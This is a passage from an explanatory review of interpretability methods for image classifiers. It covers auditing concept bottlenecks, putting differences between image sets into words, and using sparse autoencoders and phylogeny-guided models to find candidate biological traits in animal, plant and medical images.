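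The benchmark also revealed a fault in bottlenecks with automatically chosen or labelled concepts. With one such list of concepts, replacing every score with the correct answer lowered a label-free model's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded the model's own scores to yes or no. This changed none of its answers, but accuracy fell by a similar amount. The model's decisions had relied on differences such as 0.7 versus 0.9, which have no meaning for someone who reads both scores as "curved beak: yes".

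### An order for the checks

An auditor who has the bird classifier and some annotated photographs can start with the cheapest tests:

1. Round the concept scores to yes or no and run the category predictor again. A clear fall in accuracy means that the decision depends on information hidden in the decimals.
2. Train a linear classifier on the concept scores alone. If the full model is several points more accurate, it is probably bypassing the scores.
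3. Train another classifier on the true per-image concepts. If the model is far more accurate, either the concept list is incomplete or the scores contain cues to the species.
4. Correct "curved beak" in photographs where the model got it wrong. The explanation is in doubt if the species score barely moves, or if accuracy falls as more concepts are corrected.
5. Blur the beak, then the crown, then a random patch of the same size. The score for "curved beak" is poorly grounded if it hardly changes, or if blurring the crown lowers it just as much.
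6. Give the bird a straight beak and change nothing else. If the model still reports a curved one, it is describing the species it recognised and not the bird in the picture.

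## Putting the difference between two categories into words

Every check on "curved beak" so far began with a name that someone had supplied. Finding a name is a separate task. It starts with two groups of images, such as photographs of two similar species, or images in which a concept inside a model is strong and images in which it is weak. The result should be a description that a person can check against a new image. A heatmap over a bird's head is not such a description, and neither is "feature 212", even if that feature closely tracks the species.

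### Scoring an image against a description

One approach is to ask a language model what a category looks like. Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3 for useful features for distinguishing each category in a photo. For a hen, such a list includes the beak and the feathers. The vision-language model CLIP then scores the image against each item, and the category's score is the average:

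*s*(*c*, *x*) = (1 / |*D*(*c*)|) Σ *φ*(*d*, *x*)

Here *D*(*c*) is the list of descriptions for category *c*, and *φ*(*d*, *x*) is the similarity between description *d* and image *x*. Suppose the descriptions for species A score 0.30, 0.26 and 0.22, and those for species B score 0.24 and 0.26. The averages are 0.26 and 0.25, so the method classifies the image as A, and the user can see that A's first description contributed most to its score. Classification by description needs no training, unlike label-free bottleneck models, which start from similar lists but train a layer on them.

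It improved on CLIP's usual method, which compares the image with only the category's name. Across four versions of CLIP, accuracy rose by 3.2 to 4.5 percentage points on ImageNet but only 0.4 to 1.8 points on CUB, a dataset of bird images.

Because the lists are in plain language, errors are easy to spot. GPT-3's list for jackfruit included its taste and smell, which no photograph shows. For "Vespa", which in ImageNet means the scooter, its list described a wasp, because *vespa* is Italian for wasp. CLIP also made mistakes. Two of the ten images that best matched "lion, which has tawny or golden fur" were of chow chows.

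*Zero-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification Using Large Vision-Language Models* avoids the Vespa problem by starting from pictures. In this 2025 paper, a vision-language model describes ten images of each category, and a language model condenses the ten descriptions into one. The prompt calls for details that separate the object from similar ones, but the model is given no similar objects for comparison, so it may list a feature that both species share, such as a white throat.

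### How much the category's name contributes

In Menon and Vondrick's main method, CLIP always scores a description together with the animal's name, as in "lion, which has tawny or golden fur". They included the name because many descriptions are relative. For example, a mouse's "long tail" is shorter than an elephant's "short tail". But CLIP could then recognise the lion from the word "lion" and ignore the fur. In that case, the list of descriptions would look like an explanation even though it had little influence on the answer.

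Zang, Yun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Learn Discoverable Visual Concepts* by shuffling the descriptions, so that a gull might be paired with another bird's description, and then by removing the names. The table shows the accuracy on CUB, Oxford Pets (cat and dog breeds) and ImageNet.

| What CLIP compares the image with | CUB | Oxford Pets | ImageNet |
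|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 63.1% | 93.5% | 71.6% |
| Name and its own descriptions | 63.5% | 92.2% | 75.0% |
| Name and shuffled descriptions | 62.1% | 92.4% | 70.1% |
| Descriptions only | 5.3% | 6.4% | 22.1% |
| Guessing | 0.5% | 2.7% | 0.1% |

The objection is hard to answer for birds and pets. Replacing the right descriptions with wrong ones lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on CUB and not at all on Oxford Pets, while removing the names eliminated almost all accuracy. On ImageNet, the right descriptions gave 4.9 points higher accuracy than the wrong ones, so their content does matter when the categories are as different as a hen and an airliner. *Enhancing Visual Classification using Comparative Descriptors* notes in its 2024 review of earlier work that even random strings can raise accuracy when used in place of descriptions. A gain over the name alone is therefore poor evidence that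 CLIP used the listed properties.

Descriptions can help CLIP find pictures of something even when it doesn't know the name. Menon and Vondrick added five pictures of Wordle, a word game that became popular after CLIP was trained, to the ImageNet validation images. A search using GPT-3's descriptions of Wordle found all five in its top ten results, while a search using the name found none.

The score of 5.3% on CUB also reflects bad descriptions as well as CLIP's weaknesses. "A fish-eating bird" is true of a California gull, but few photographs show one eating. Zang and colleagues therefore looked for descriptions that a vision-language model can recognise without the name. They took three million captioned images from the web, had a language model list properties of the things in the captions, and ranked each property by its mutual information:

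*I* = Σ *P*(*x*, *y*) log [*P*(*x*, *y*) / (*P*(*x*) *P*(*y*))]

In this formula, *x* is CLIP's similarity between the property and an image, and *y* is whether the language model considers the property relevant to the caption. Suppose the property is relevant to half the captions. Then *x* and *y* share 1 bit of information if CLIP's score is high for exactly the images with those captions, and none if it is high equally often for the rest. "White belly" does well by this measure and "social birds" does badly.

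With the selected properties, a linear classifier trained on labelled photographs reached 83.4% accuracy on CUB, compared with 68.5% for properties chosen by a language model alone. People who checked correctly classified birds judged that the properties with the most weight described the bird 67% of the time, up from 24%, so about a third of the main properties behind correct answers still didn't fit the bird in the picture.

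### Comparing two sets of photographs

Readers can't tell from a list of a husky's features which of them a malamute lacks. In *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compare two sets of images, A and B, and look for a description that is true more often of A than of B. Their method, VisDiff, first proposes differences and then ranks them.

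VisDiff picks 20 images from each of two sets, A and B. The captioning model BLIP-2 describes each image, and GPT-4 uses the 40 captions to suggest ten differences between the sets. Three rounds with different samples give about 30 candidates. Some will hold only for the sampled images, so CLIP then scores every image in both sets against each candidate. VisDiff ranks candidates by AUROC, the probability that a random image from A scores higher than a random image from B. If three images from A score 0.30, 0.27 and 0.22 for "spotted wings", and three from B score 0.25, 0.20 and 0.18, the image from A scores higher in 8 of the 9 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.89. A description that doesn't help tell the sets apart would get about 0.5. VisDiff also drops candidates whose scores don't differ significantly between the sets.

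To test the method, the researchers had GPT-4 write 150 pairs of phrases at three levels of difficulty, and collected 100 images from Bing for each phrase. GPT-4 also marked the answers, giving 1 for a match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 otherwise. Its marks had a correlation of 0.80 with the average marks of four people. The table gives the average mark for each method's first answer and, for the hard pairs, also for the best of its first five answers.

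| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the average embeddings and put the result into words | 48% | 13% | 12% | 23% |
| Show GPT-4V all 40 images in one grid, rank with CLIP | 95% | 75% | 57% | 74% |
| VisDiff (2023) | 88% | 75% | 61% | 80% |
| VisDiff with fuller descriptions of each set (2025) | 90% | 77% | 66% | 82% |

Subtraction works for "clipart of a dog" minus "a dog", but "cat" minus "dog" has no obvious meaning. The grid, which combines 40 photographs into one picture, did best on easy pairs and fell behind on hard ones, probably because shrinking the photographs loses detail.

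The last row comes from *ImageSet2Text* (Riccio, Galati and colleagues, 2025), a system that describes each set separately before VisDiff compares the two. A language model generates questions about ten random images and turns the answers into a hypothesis, such as "the desert is golden yellow". CLIP checks the hypothesis against the whole set, starting with a more general version ("a warm colour"), and the system keeps the most specific version that at least 80% of the images support. The gain on hard pairs is two or three out of 50. The 80% rule would also discard a useful trait visible in only 70% of the photographs, such as a mark on the underside of a wing.

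These marks are too generous for judging how well an answer tells animals apart. The pairs listed in the supplement to *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* include golden retrievers and Labradors, and Bengal and Siamese cats. The answer "golden retrievers" gets full marks, but it only repeats the category, which doesn't help someone who doesn't know the breeds. A few pairs do require a visible property, such as butterflies with spotted or striped wings and birds with iridescent or matte plumage. The images also come from a web search, so some may not show what the phrase describes. People who wrote their own differences for each pair judged 96% of the official answers correct, but only 76% of the official answers matched something they had written.

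VisDiff still works fairly well when the sets are mixed. When the researchers swapped 30% of the images between the two hard sets, the score for its first answer fell from 63% to 49%. This tolerance matters for animals because a distinguishing mark is often out of view.

If a user gives VisDiff photographs of two species, it describes how the photographs differ. To learn about a classifier, the user has to sort the images by the classifier's behaviour. Dunlap and colleagues compared images that two ResNet classifiers got wrong with images they got right, and "people interacting with objects" was one of the top two descriptions. They then used a separate program to find images with people. In categories with about as many images with people as without, ResNet-50's accuracy was 67.2% with people and 70.0% without, and ResNet-101's was 68.8% and 72.3%. Checking the description this way is good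 practice because the results could have shown it to be wrong. The drop in accuracy is real but small, so the presence of people explains only a few of the errors.

### Finer differences in 2025 and 2026

Newer tests are closer to the problem of telling two similar animals apart. *VLM-SubtleBench* (2026) contains about 13,000 questions about subtle differences between two images, along with human descriptions of the differences in 1,200 pairs. *VDiff-Bench* (2026) replaces GPT-4's marking with multiple-choice questions in which the model has to pick the true difference from plausible false ones, so scoring is exact. This tests whether a model can recognise a difference already stated, which is easier than finding it. A difference between two photographs may also be between the two individual animals rather than their species, and only sets of images can show which.

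*RadDiff* (2026) applies the two-set task to medical scans, with 57 pairs whose differences experts have validated. An equivalent for animals would need taxonomists to supply the answers.

Fine differences remain a weak point, as a test on fish shows. *FishNet++* (2025) asked Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model, whether a named species was present in a photograph. The model could reject a species chosen at random, but when the named species was a look-alike, it mostly answered "yes" and on average did slightly worse than guessing. Stronger models have come out since, but a model may still describe two similar species fluently without being able to tell them apart in a photograph.

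### Searching for words without knowing the categories

*Evolving Interpretable Visual Classifiers with Large Language Models* (Chiquier, Mall and Vondrick, 2024) describes a method that uses no class names. The program is given only the training images and which of them belong together. As in classification by description, it scores an image by averaging CLIP's similarity between the image and each attribute in a list, but the lists start as random words and improve by evolution.

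The program keeps a bank of attempts, each with one list of words per category. In every round it selects several attempts, favouring the better ones, and gives the language model Llama 2 their lists for one category, ordered from worst to best. Llama 2 writes a new list that continues the trend. The program tests this list on the training images using CLIP and adds the best new attempt to the bank. An earlier stage separates each category from unrelated things and from its relatives, so the search begins with words that at least suit the category. Without this stage, the search might settle on unrelated words that happen to separate the training images.

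The researchers tested five families of similar species from iNaturalist, a collection of photographs by citizen scientists. Wrasses, a family of fish, are the only animals among them.

| Family | Guessing | Name only | Name and GPT-3's descriptions | GPT-3's descriptions only | Evolved attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lichens | 16.7% | 23.3% | 30.0% | 28.3% | 48.3% |
| Wrasses | 20% | 32.0% | 34.0% | 16.0% | 44.0% |
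| Wild ryes | 20% | 32.0% | 36.0% | 22.0% | 58.0% |
| Manzanitas (shrubs) | 20% | 26.0% | 28.0% | 18.0% | 58.0% |
| Bulrushes | 20% | 26.0% | 20.0% | 24.0% | 42.0% |

The evolved attributes did best in every family, even though the methods in the third and fourth columns had the species' names. But the program learned from labelled photographs, an advantage the other three methods in the table lacked. A fourth competing method, which learned from the same photographs by adjusting words with gradients, reached 40% on wild ryes but no more than 23.3% on any other family. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 50 or 60 images per family, and if so, the lead on wrasses is five images. Showing Llama 2 one earlier list instead of ten cut the wrasse score from 44% to 24%, so much of the accuracy seems to depend on the record of past attempts.

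Some of the attributes describe what sets a species apart from its relatives, as a naturalist might hope. The lichens are all orange or yellow, so their attributes mostly describe structure and mention colour only where a species differs from the rest, as in "reddish tint". The first list for the greenleaf manzanita included green leaves, but the final list did not, because its relatives have green leaves too.

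The list for squirreltail, one of the five wild ryes, consisted of names of desert plants. Squirreltail is the only one of the five that commonly grows in dry places, so the list reflected the backgrounds of the photographs. Chiquier and colleagues rightly point out that having the rule in words lets anyone see this problem at once. A less obvious danger is that the search can select a phrase because it separates two species for CLIP, even if the phrase means something else, or nothing, to a person.

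### What people call the things a network has found

People can also do the naming. In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) gave five annotators heatmaps from a bird classifier. To make the heatmaps, the researchers first trained a small extra network that reproduced the classifier's score for each species from five features instead of 4,096. For each photograph of a bird from one of 12 species, they kept the fewest features that made up 90% of the evidence for the species, usually two or three, and drew a heatmap for each feature. The annotators sorted the maps into groups of their own choosing, named the groups, and left out maps that made no sense to them.

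In most species, the annotators left about 20% to 40% of the maps unnamed. They largely agreed on which ones. The most common outcome was that all five named a map, followed by none of them naming it. Some unnamed maps highlighted the edge of the picture or a patch of background. Others were clear enough, but there were too few similar maps to form a group. Most photographs had at least one named map, but most annotators named every map in fewer than half of the photographs.

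The annotators agreed more on how to group the maps than on what to call the groups. When the researchers paired each group from one annotator with at most one from another, the pairs covered 78% of the maps that both had named. Allowing one person's group to match several of another's raised this to 91%. Within the one-to-one pairs, the names were equivalent, like "beak" and "nose", for only 57% of the maps. Also counting names where one includes the other, as "wing" includes "open wing", raised the figure to 98%. The annotators apparently noticed the same things but described them at different levels of detail. A fixed vocabulary would remove much of this disagreement.

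A fixed vocabulary limits how people can describe visual concepts, as a study of cats and dogs shows. In *Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (2023) grouped the feature maps of two networks by where in the image they responded most strongly. For 12 of these clusters, they showed 24 participants, 11 of them computer experts, images of eight cats and eight dogs with the important regions highlighted. The participants chose from 13 proposed concepts, mostly parts of the animal. For each cluster, most votes went to one or two concepts, and experts and non-experts agreed. Eyes and muzzles were the most common choices.

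The same cluster often had different names for cats and dogs, so a single name would be wrong for one of the animals. One cluster showed the ears of cats but the muzzle and eyes of dogs. Another highlighted the eyes of dogs but the background behind cats. A third was clear for dogs but had no recognisable form for cats.

A list of body parts also leaves out properties such as colour. In a second task, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues trained another network on 50 dark cats and 50 beige dogs, so that colour alone could separate them. Participants were asked which network highlighted only the parts that matter for telling cats from dogs, and they chose the ordinary network over the biased one in 77% of comparisons. They could see that something was wrong with the biased network, but they could not use "muzzle" and "paws" to say that it might be relying on dark fur.

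The bird annotators could use any words, and they too mostly named parts. With one annotator's names, the explanation for 88% of the network's decisions about the black-capped vireo was just "eye". That could refer to the colour of the iris, a ring around the eye or the contrast with the cap. Every bird has eyes, so the word doesn't help identify a vireo.

### Sorting new images with the words alone

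A good name for a difference should let someone sort images they have never seen using only the words. A difference between two species can be tested by giving a person the description and a shuffled set of new photographs to sort into two piles. The person shouldn't see the species' names, which would let them rely on what they already know. *Decompose, Compare, and Decide* (2026) takes this precaution when it tests multimodal models on example pictures, replacing every category name with "Class 1", "Class 2" and so on. Zang and colleagues ran a machine version of the test, in which CLIP scored 5.3% on CUB using only descriptions.

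With two species and 20 photographs, guessing produces 15 or more correct answers about 2% of the time, so even a small trial can expose a useless description. A middling score can come from a good description of a mark that is often hidden. Suppose the mark shows in 60% of the photographs, and a person is right 95% of the time when it shows and guesses otherwise. The expected score is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. Letting people answer "can't tell" distinguishes this case from a vague description. A second group should sort the same photographs using a description of a different pair of species, because people may tell the species apart partly by means other than the description.

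A test of the name given to a concept inside a model should sort images into piles by the model's score for that concept instead of by species. Gu and colleagues tested written descriptions in this way, using GPT-5.6-Terra in place of a person. For bird features, the descriptions did only somewhat better than guessing.

A description can also pass the test by describing the background instead of the grass. "Desert plants" would probably help a reader pick out squirreltail in the iNaturalist photographs. If the test were repeated with each grass cut out of its background, that description would no longer help, but a description of the seed head would work as well as before.

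## Looking for traits that nobody has named

A description can pass a sorting test without adding to what specialists already know. One study gives some reason to think that classifiers use traits specialists have not described. Knyshov, Hoang and Weirauch adapted a classifier to museum images of closely related plant bugs. Using only the upper side of the body, it reached 80–90% accuracy and did 10–20% better than a specialist who had the same images. The classifier may have relied on differences that nobody had described, or it may only have combined familiar ones more consistently.

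Studies that look for such differences can recover a known trait, propose a candidate, or confirm a new trait. A study recovers a known trait when its method finds, without any hint, a property that specialists already use. Recovery is evidence about the method, because specialists already know the answer. A candidate is a property that separates two groups of photographs but matches no documented trait. It is only a hypothesis about the animals until someone confirms it by measuring it on other specimens, without the model, and ruling out other explanations.

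### Matching features to known parts

In a study first posted in November 2025, Beattie and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders could support this kind of search. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on the activations of DINOv3, a vision model that learned from images without labels, using 256 patches from each ImageNet photograph. They then compared the features with labels from ADE20k, which were not used to train the autoencoders. These labels come from annotators who outlined objects and surfaces such as people, roads and beds.

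They also tried three older ways of breaking activations into components. K-means sorts patches into clusters. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most. Semi-non-negative matrix factorisation resembles the factorisation in CRAFT, except that the components can have negative entries. For each of the 151 categories, the researchers picked the best-matching component and calculated its average precision, which is high when patches that show the object rank above the rest. Purity is the share of a component's 16 strongest patches that have the same label.

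| Method | Mean average precision | Categories with a precision of at least 0.3 | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.031 | 2.6% | 79.5% |
| PCA | 0.093 | 7.9% | 61.2% |
| Semi-non-negative factorisation | 0.088 | 7.9% | 69.6% |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 0.224 | 26.4% | 74.8% |
| Matryoshka autoencoder with TopK | 0.389 | 57.6% | 78.8% |

K-means had the highest purity because a cluster can consist almost entirely of road and still contain only a small part of all the road in the photographs. The autoencoders did much better on the other two measures. Dictionary size alone doesn't explain the difference, because k-means had as many clusters as the autoencoders had features.

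The choice of vision model also matters. When the researchers replaced DINOv3 with Perception Encoder, the best autoencoder design matched only 9.2% of the categories. This kind of search can only find properties that the vision model represents in a form the autoencoder can separate.

In the next test, the researchers trained autoencoders on 56,300 fish images and checked the features against ten body parts that people had outlined in 4,600 other images. Seven of the ten parts, such as the head or the dorsal fin, had a feature with an average precision of at least 0.3. The method recovered known anatomy, and did so well for one that had no part labels.

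Parts that covered few patches were much harder to recover. Some of this difference may come from using average precision as the measure, since even a random ranking scores about the part's share of the patches. But Beattie and colleagues conclude that rare structures may need more images, targeted sampling or a different algorithm. This weakness matters more for finding new traits than for recovering known ones, because people probably name the large, common parts of an animal first, so unnamed traits are likely to be small, rare or both.

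### Ranking features that separate two butterflies

A biologist can't look through 16,384 features one by one, so the third test added a ranking. Beattie and colleagues trained new autoencoders on 24,800 images of *Heliconius* butterflies and chose three pairs of mimics, each with one subspecies of *Heliconius erato* and one of *Heliconius melpomene*. They used the subspecies labels only to rank the features, not to train the autoencoders.

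For each photograph of the upper side of the wings, the method records a feature's highest value on any patch. It then compares every photograph of one subspecies with every photograph of the other. The Mann–Whitney statistic *U* counts the pairs in which the first subspecies has the higher value, and a tie counts as half. With *n*₁ and *n*₂ photographs, the feature's selectivity is

selectivity = 2 × |*U* / (*n*₁*n*₂) − 0.5|

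With ten photographs of each subspecies, there are 100 pairs. If the first subspecies has the higher value in 93 of them, the selectivity is 2 × |0.93 − 0.5| = 0.86. Because of the absolute value, a feature scores the same whichever subspecies has the higher values. A selectivity of 1 means perfect separation, and 0 means the feature does no better than chance. The fraction *U* / (*n*₁*n*₂), here 0.93, is the AUROC, which VisDiff also uses to rank descriptions.

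A co-author who specialises in *Heliconius* wing patterns examined the five features with the highest selectivity for each pair.

| *H. erato* and *H. melpomene* subspecies | Known trait matched by the top feature | Matches among the top five |
|---|---|---|
| *cyrbia* and *cythera* | Fringe of the hindwing | 3 |
| *lativitta* and *malleti* | Shape of the hindwing rays | 5 |
| *notabilis* and *plesseni* | Position of the red forewing patch | 4 |

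In every pair, the top feature matched a known diagnostic trait, as did 60% to 100% of the top five. Recovering these known traits is impressive because the butterflies look so alike. However, the 12 matches cover only three traits, since all the matches within a pair concern the same part of the wing. The list for each pair combined features from autoencoders trained with different settings, so several autoencoders may have found the same trait. This repetition makes the trait more credible but leaves a biologist with fewer than five separate leads per pair.

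Three features did not count as matches. Two of them may respond to the shape of a red forewing patch, but their activations were too diffuse for the specialist to be sure. The third marked a white patch on the upper forewing of *H. erato notabilis*. No well-documented trait in that part of the wing distinguishes this subspecies from its mimic, so the patch is a candidate for a new one. Beattie and colleagues do not claim a new biological finding and leave the search for one to future work.

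The evidence for the ranking would be stronger if the specialist had also judged lower-ranked features without knowing their rank. We don't know how often a feature with low selectivity would also have seemed to match a known trait. Among the photographs labelled *H. melpomene*, the one with the highest value for the hindwing-ray feature turned out to show *H. erato*. This supports the method, because the feature's value reflected the wing rather than the label.

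Selectivity can also miss real traits. Because it uses only the highest value on any patch, a broad band and a narrow one may get the same score. It ranks features one at a time, so it would miss two properties that separate the animals only in combination. The ranking also doesn't involve a classifier, so a high score describes only the photographs.

### How chance produces perfect features

Searching thousands of features makes it easy to find one that separates a few specimens by luck. Suppose a biologist has five specimens of each subspecies, and a feature has nothing to do with the difference between them. If its ten values are all different, chance decides which five specimens have the highest values. There are 252 ways to choose five specimens from ten, and two of them separate the subspecies perfectly, one in each direction. The probability is therefore 2/252, or about 0.8%. Across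 a dictionary of 16,384 unrelated features, the expected number of perfect ones is

16,384 × 2/252 ≈ 130

All 130 would have a selectivity of 1, so selectivity couldn't distinguish a real trait from the others. That number falls quickly as the sample grows.

| Specimens per subspecies | Probability that one unrelated feature looks perfect | Expected number among 16,384 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2/252 | 130 |
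| 7 | 2/3,432 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 2/184,756 | 0.18 |

These figures assume that no two specimens have the same value. Sparse features are often zero, and ties at zero lower the figures. A feature can look perfect only if it is active in all five specimens of at least one subspecies. If it is active in only two specimens of one subspecies and no others, *U* is 17.5 out of 25 and the selectivity is only 0.4. But taking the highest value across hundreds of patches makes zeros less common, so ties offer only partial protection.

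A permutation test accounts for the ties automatically. The biologist shuffles the subspecies labels, recalculates the selectivity of every feature and records the highest value. After 1,000 shuffles, these values show how selective the best feature can look when the labels mean nothing. If the best real feature has a selectivity of 0.95 and 200 of the shuffles reach at least that value, luck is a reasonable explanation. The search in each shuffle must include every dictionary the biologist searched, because each one adds chances of a lucky match. Several photographs of the same butterfly should count as one specimen.

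Specialists had independently established the three recovered *Heliconius* traits, so those don't depend on this argument, but the white patch has no such support. A larger sample would make a chance result less likely, but it wouldn't remove a systematic difference between the photographs. If one museum had photographed most of the *notabilis* specimens under warmer lamps, a feature that detects yellowish light could distinguish them across thousands of images.

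### Using the evolutionary tree

Selectivity doesn't distinguish between differences that come from ancestry, the environment or the animal's position in the photograph. *Discovering Novel Biological Traits From Images Using Phylogeny-Guided Neural Networks* (Elhamod, Uyeda and colleagues, 2023) introduces Phylo-NN, a system meant to separate the differences that follow ancestry from the rest. Phylo-NN learns from photographs and the evolutionary tree of the species in them. It turns each photograph into a sequence of codes from a fixed, learned list, and it can rebuild the picture from that sequence.

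One part of the sequence has four segments, one for each level of the tree from distant ancestors down to the species. Training minimises

loss = Σ *β*(*i*) × (error in identifying the group at level *i* from segments 1 to *i*)

where *β*(*i*) sets the weight of each level. The first segment must therefore be enough to place a fish in a broad group, the first two must place it in a narrower one, and all four must identify the species. The rest of the sequence holds what the system needs to redraw the picture but can't learn from the tree, such as pose. To keep ancestry out of this part, a second network tries to predict the fish's place in the tree from it, and Phylo-NN trains to make those predictions fail.

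The researchers used about 11,000 photographs of 38 fish species. For each pair of species, they compared the difference between the codes with the distance between the species on the tree and with differences in eight body traits that experts had measured. The table gives the rank correlations for whole species.

| Model | Correlation with the tree | Correlation with measured traits |
|---|---|---|
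| Phylo-NN | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Concept whitening, which learns species names but no tree | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| The same type of image coder without names or tree | 0.24 | 0.31 |

The result for the tree is partly circular, because Phylo-NN was trained on that tree. The measured traits are a more independent test, although the researchers had adjusted them to emphasise ancestry. On that test, Phylo-NN only matched the model that was given the species' names.

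Its main advantage is that a user can change one level of ancestry at a time. Elhamod and colleagues replaced a goldfish's codes step by step with those of a green sunfish, redrawing the picture at each stage. The goldfish's V-shaped tail became rounded as soon as they replaced the codes unrelated to ancestry. They suggest that the environment may affect tail shape more than ancestry does. The pectoral fin, just behind the gill cover, changed shape and position only at later levels of the tree. They interpret this as a late change in fish evolution, which agrees with what biologists already knew.

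The pectoral fin is a known trait that the method recovered. The difference in the tails is plain to see, but the explanation for it is still a hypothesis. Two simpler explanations are possible. Some information about ancestry may have leaked into the wrong part of the sequence, or the two fish may have had their tails spread differently. Repeating the exchange with many specimens of each species would help to settle which explanation is right.

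In another test, the researchers left three species out of training. Each one's codes were closest to those of a related species, with a divergence of 0.43 to 0.48, compared with 0.62 to 0.73 for more distant species. This could help to place an unfamiliar fish on the tree, but it doesn't show which trait is responsible. The researchers leave linking each code to a region of the image for future work. Despite the paper's title, they propose hypotheses and do not confirm a new trait.

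Botanists have looked for candidate traits more directly, by describing heatmaps in botanical terms. In *Decoding family-level features for modern and fossil leaves from computer-vision heat maps*, Spagnuolo, Wilf and Serre (2022) scored where the strongest regions lay on each leaf. According to Penn State, Spagnuolo analysed more than 3,000 maps covering 930 genera in 14 families of flowering plants. For the rose family, the regions matched features that botanists already use, such as narrow teeth along the edge. For the coffee family, whose leaves have no teeth, the maps highlighted slight curves in the margin that botanists have seldom studied. These curves are a candidate trait, although a heatmap shows only that something at the margin matters.

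### Turning features into written annotations

A biologist who wants to compare hundreds of species needs written descriptions of their traits. In *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images*, Pahuja, Stevens and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline that writes these descriptions automatically. It uses a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features and works on BIOSCAN-5M, a large collection of insect images that also includes some spiders.

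The pipeline first calculates each feature's share of all strong feature activations in a species, then does the same for the genus. It keeps a feature if both shares exceed a minimum and the share is higher in the species than in the genus. It then takes three images of the species and draws boxes around the patches where the feature is active. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, describes the boxed parts and lists what they have in common.

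The resulting dataset has 80,800 annotations for 19,100 images of 736 species, or about 4.2 per image. Three raters scored samples of 30 descriptions from 1 to 5. Descriptions that used the boxes averaged 3.91, compared with 3.15 when the model described three whole images without them. The raters had worked on the paper, so independent raters might have given lower scores, but the boxes probably do help the model describe one part accurately.

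An accurate description may not be diagnostic. The paper's example of a description with a perfect score is "Thin, elongated, light brown, segmented", for a leg. The paper also uses these words to describe two spiders from different genera. The features behind the descriptions may capture something more specific, but a reader couldn't use the annotations to tell the spiders apart.

The selection rule is also weak. It accepts a feature that makes up 1.2% of the activations in a species and 1.1% in its genus, even if chance could easily produce that gap. Raising the minimum share doesn't solve the problem. In a trial with 1,000 images, a minimum of 0.3% gave 7,897 annotations, while a minimum of 1% left only 20, with a lower average rating (3.58).

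Pahuja and colleagues also used the annotations to train BioCLIP, a vision-language model for living things. Its accuracy on field photographs of insects rose from 34.8% to 39.9%. Training on the same images with only the species' names raised it to 39.6%, so the trait descriptions added 0.3 points. The pipeline describes visible parts quickly, and some of its annotations may be worth following up. But it doesn't test whether a description separates two species, so it is too early to call the annotations even candidate traits.

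### Unexpected features in medical images

Medical researchers have studied unexpected features in more detail, partly because they often have records of each patient's age, sex and test results. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2024) applied StylEx, which edits one property of an image at a time, to classifiers for eight tasks. The images were photographs of the outside of the eye, photographs of the retina and chest X-rays. Doctors already perform some of the tasks, such as spotting a cataract, but aren't trained to do others, such as judging blood sugar from a photograph of an eye.

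A panel of clinicians, social scientists and engineers then discussed what each edit showed and why it might affect the prediction. In a shorter account with the same title, Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024) list the panel's four categories: associations that are already known, those in the clinical literature that could use a further statistical check, new ones that deserve investigation, and those that probably reflect confounding or bias. The table gives some of the panel's interpretations.

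| Prediction | Change that made it more likely | Panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Spoke-shaped marks in the lens | Known |
| Smoker | Wider veins in the retina | Known |
| High blood sugar | Paler edge of the eyelid | Possibly new |
| Low haemoglobin | Thicker eyeliner | Probably confounded by sex and age |

The patients' records help to explain the eyeliner. The researchers had also trained the classifier to predict sex, and thicker eyeliner made it more likely to predict "female". Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so makeup can help to predict it despite having no biological connection to blood. A classifier could similarly use a male trait to identify a butterfly subspecies if most of that subspecies' specimens were male.

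The pale eyelid is a candidate because it may be a subtle sign of disease in the glands along the lid, which is more common in people with diabetes. The panel listed other possible causes, including medication, irritants and makeup. Another reason for caution is that the classifier for high blood sugar was the weakest of the eight, with an AUROC of 0.70, below the study's target of roughly 0.8.

Some confounding comes from how patients enter a dataset. A grey ring around the cornea thickens with age, and blood sugar tends to rise with age, yet a thicker ring made the classifier less likely to predict high blood sugar. The photographs came from a screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the panel suspected that the older patients who remained were unusually healthy. Museum collections can be biased in a similar way if collectors kept only the largest or least damaged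 specimens.

The panel could think of an explanation for most of these results, including some that were the opposite of what it expected. For example, more visible blood vessels behind the retina made the classifier more likely to predict "male", which contradicted earlier research. The panel suggested that short-sightedness or pigmentation might differ between the men and women in the dataset. That may be right, but if experts can explain a difference in either direction, a plausible mechanism is weak evidence for a new trait. The panel's discussion is more useful as a list of alternative explanations to test.

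Even the direction of an effect can be unclear until someone measures it. The paper's summary links a prediction of "abnormal" to underexposed chest X-rays, but its results section links it to overexposed ones. Measuring the brightness of the original X-rays would be a simple way to check which is correct.

Lang and colleagues acknowledge that experts could see some of the edits but couldn't describe what had changed. Since StylEx works best on images of one standard kind, it would suit photographs of pinned butterflies better than photographs of wild animals.

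### A feature that experts learned to recognise

A deep learning system linked a pattern involving fat cells near colon tumours with patients' survival. In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning-Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023), pathologists learned to recognise this pattern and scored it on an independent set of archived cases. Their scores separated patients by risk, so the pattern was informative even when people identified it instead of the model.

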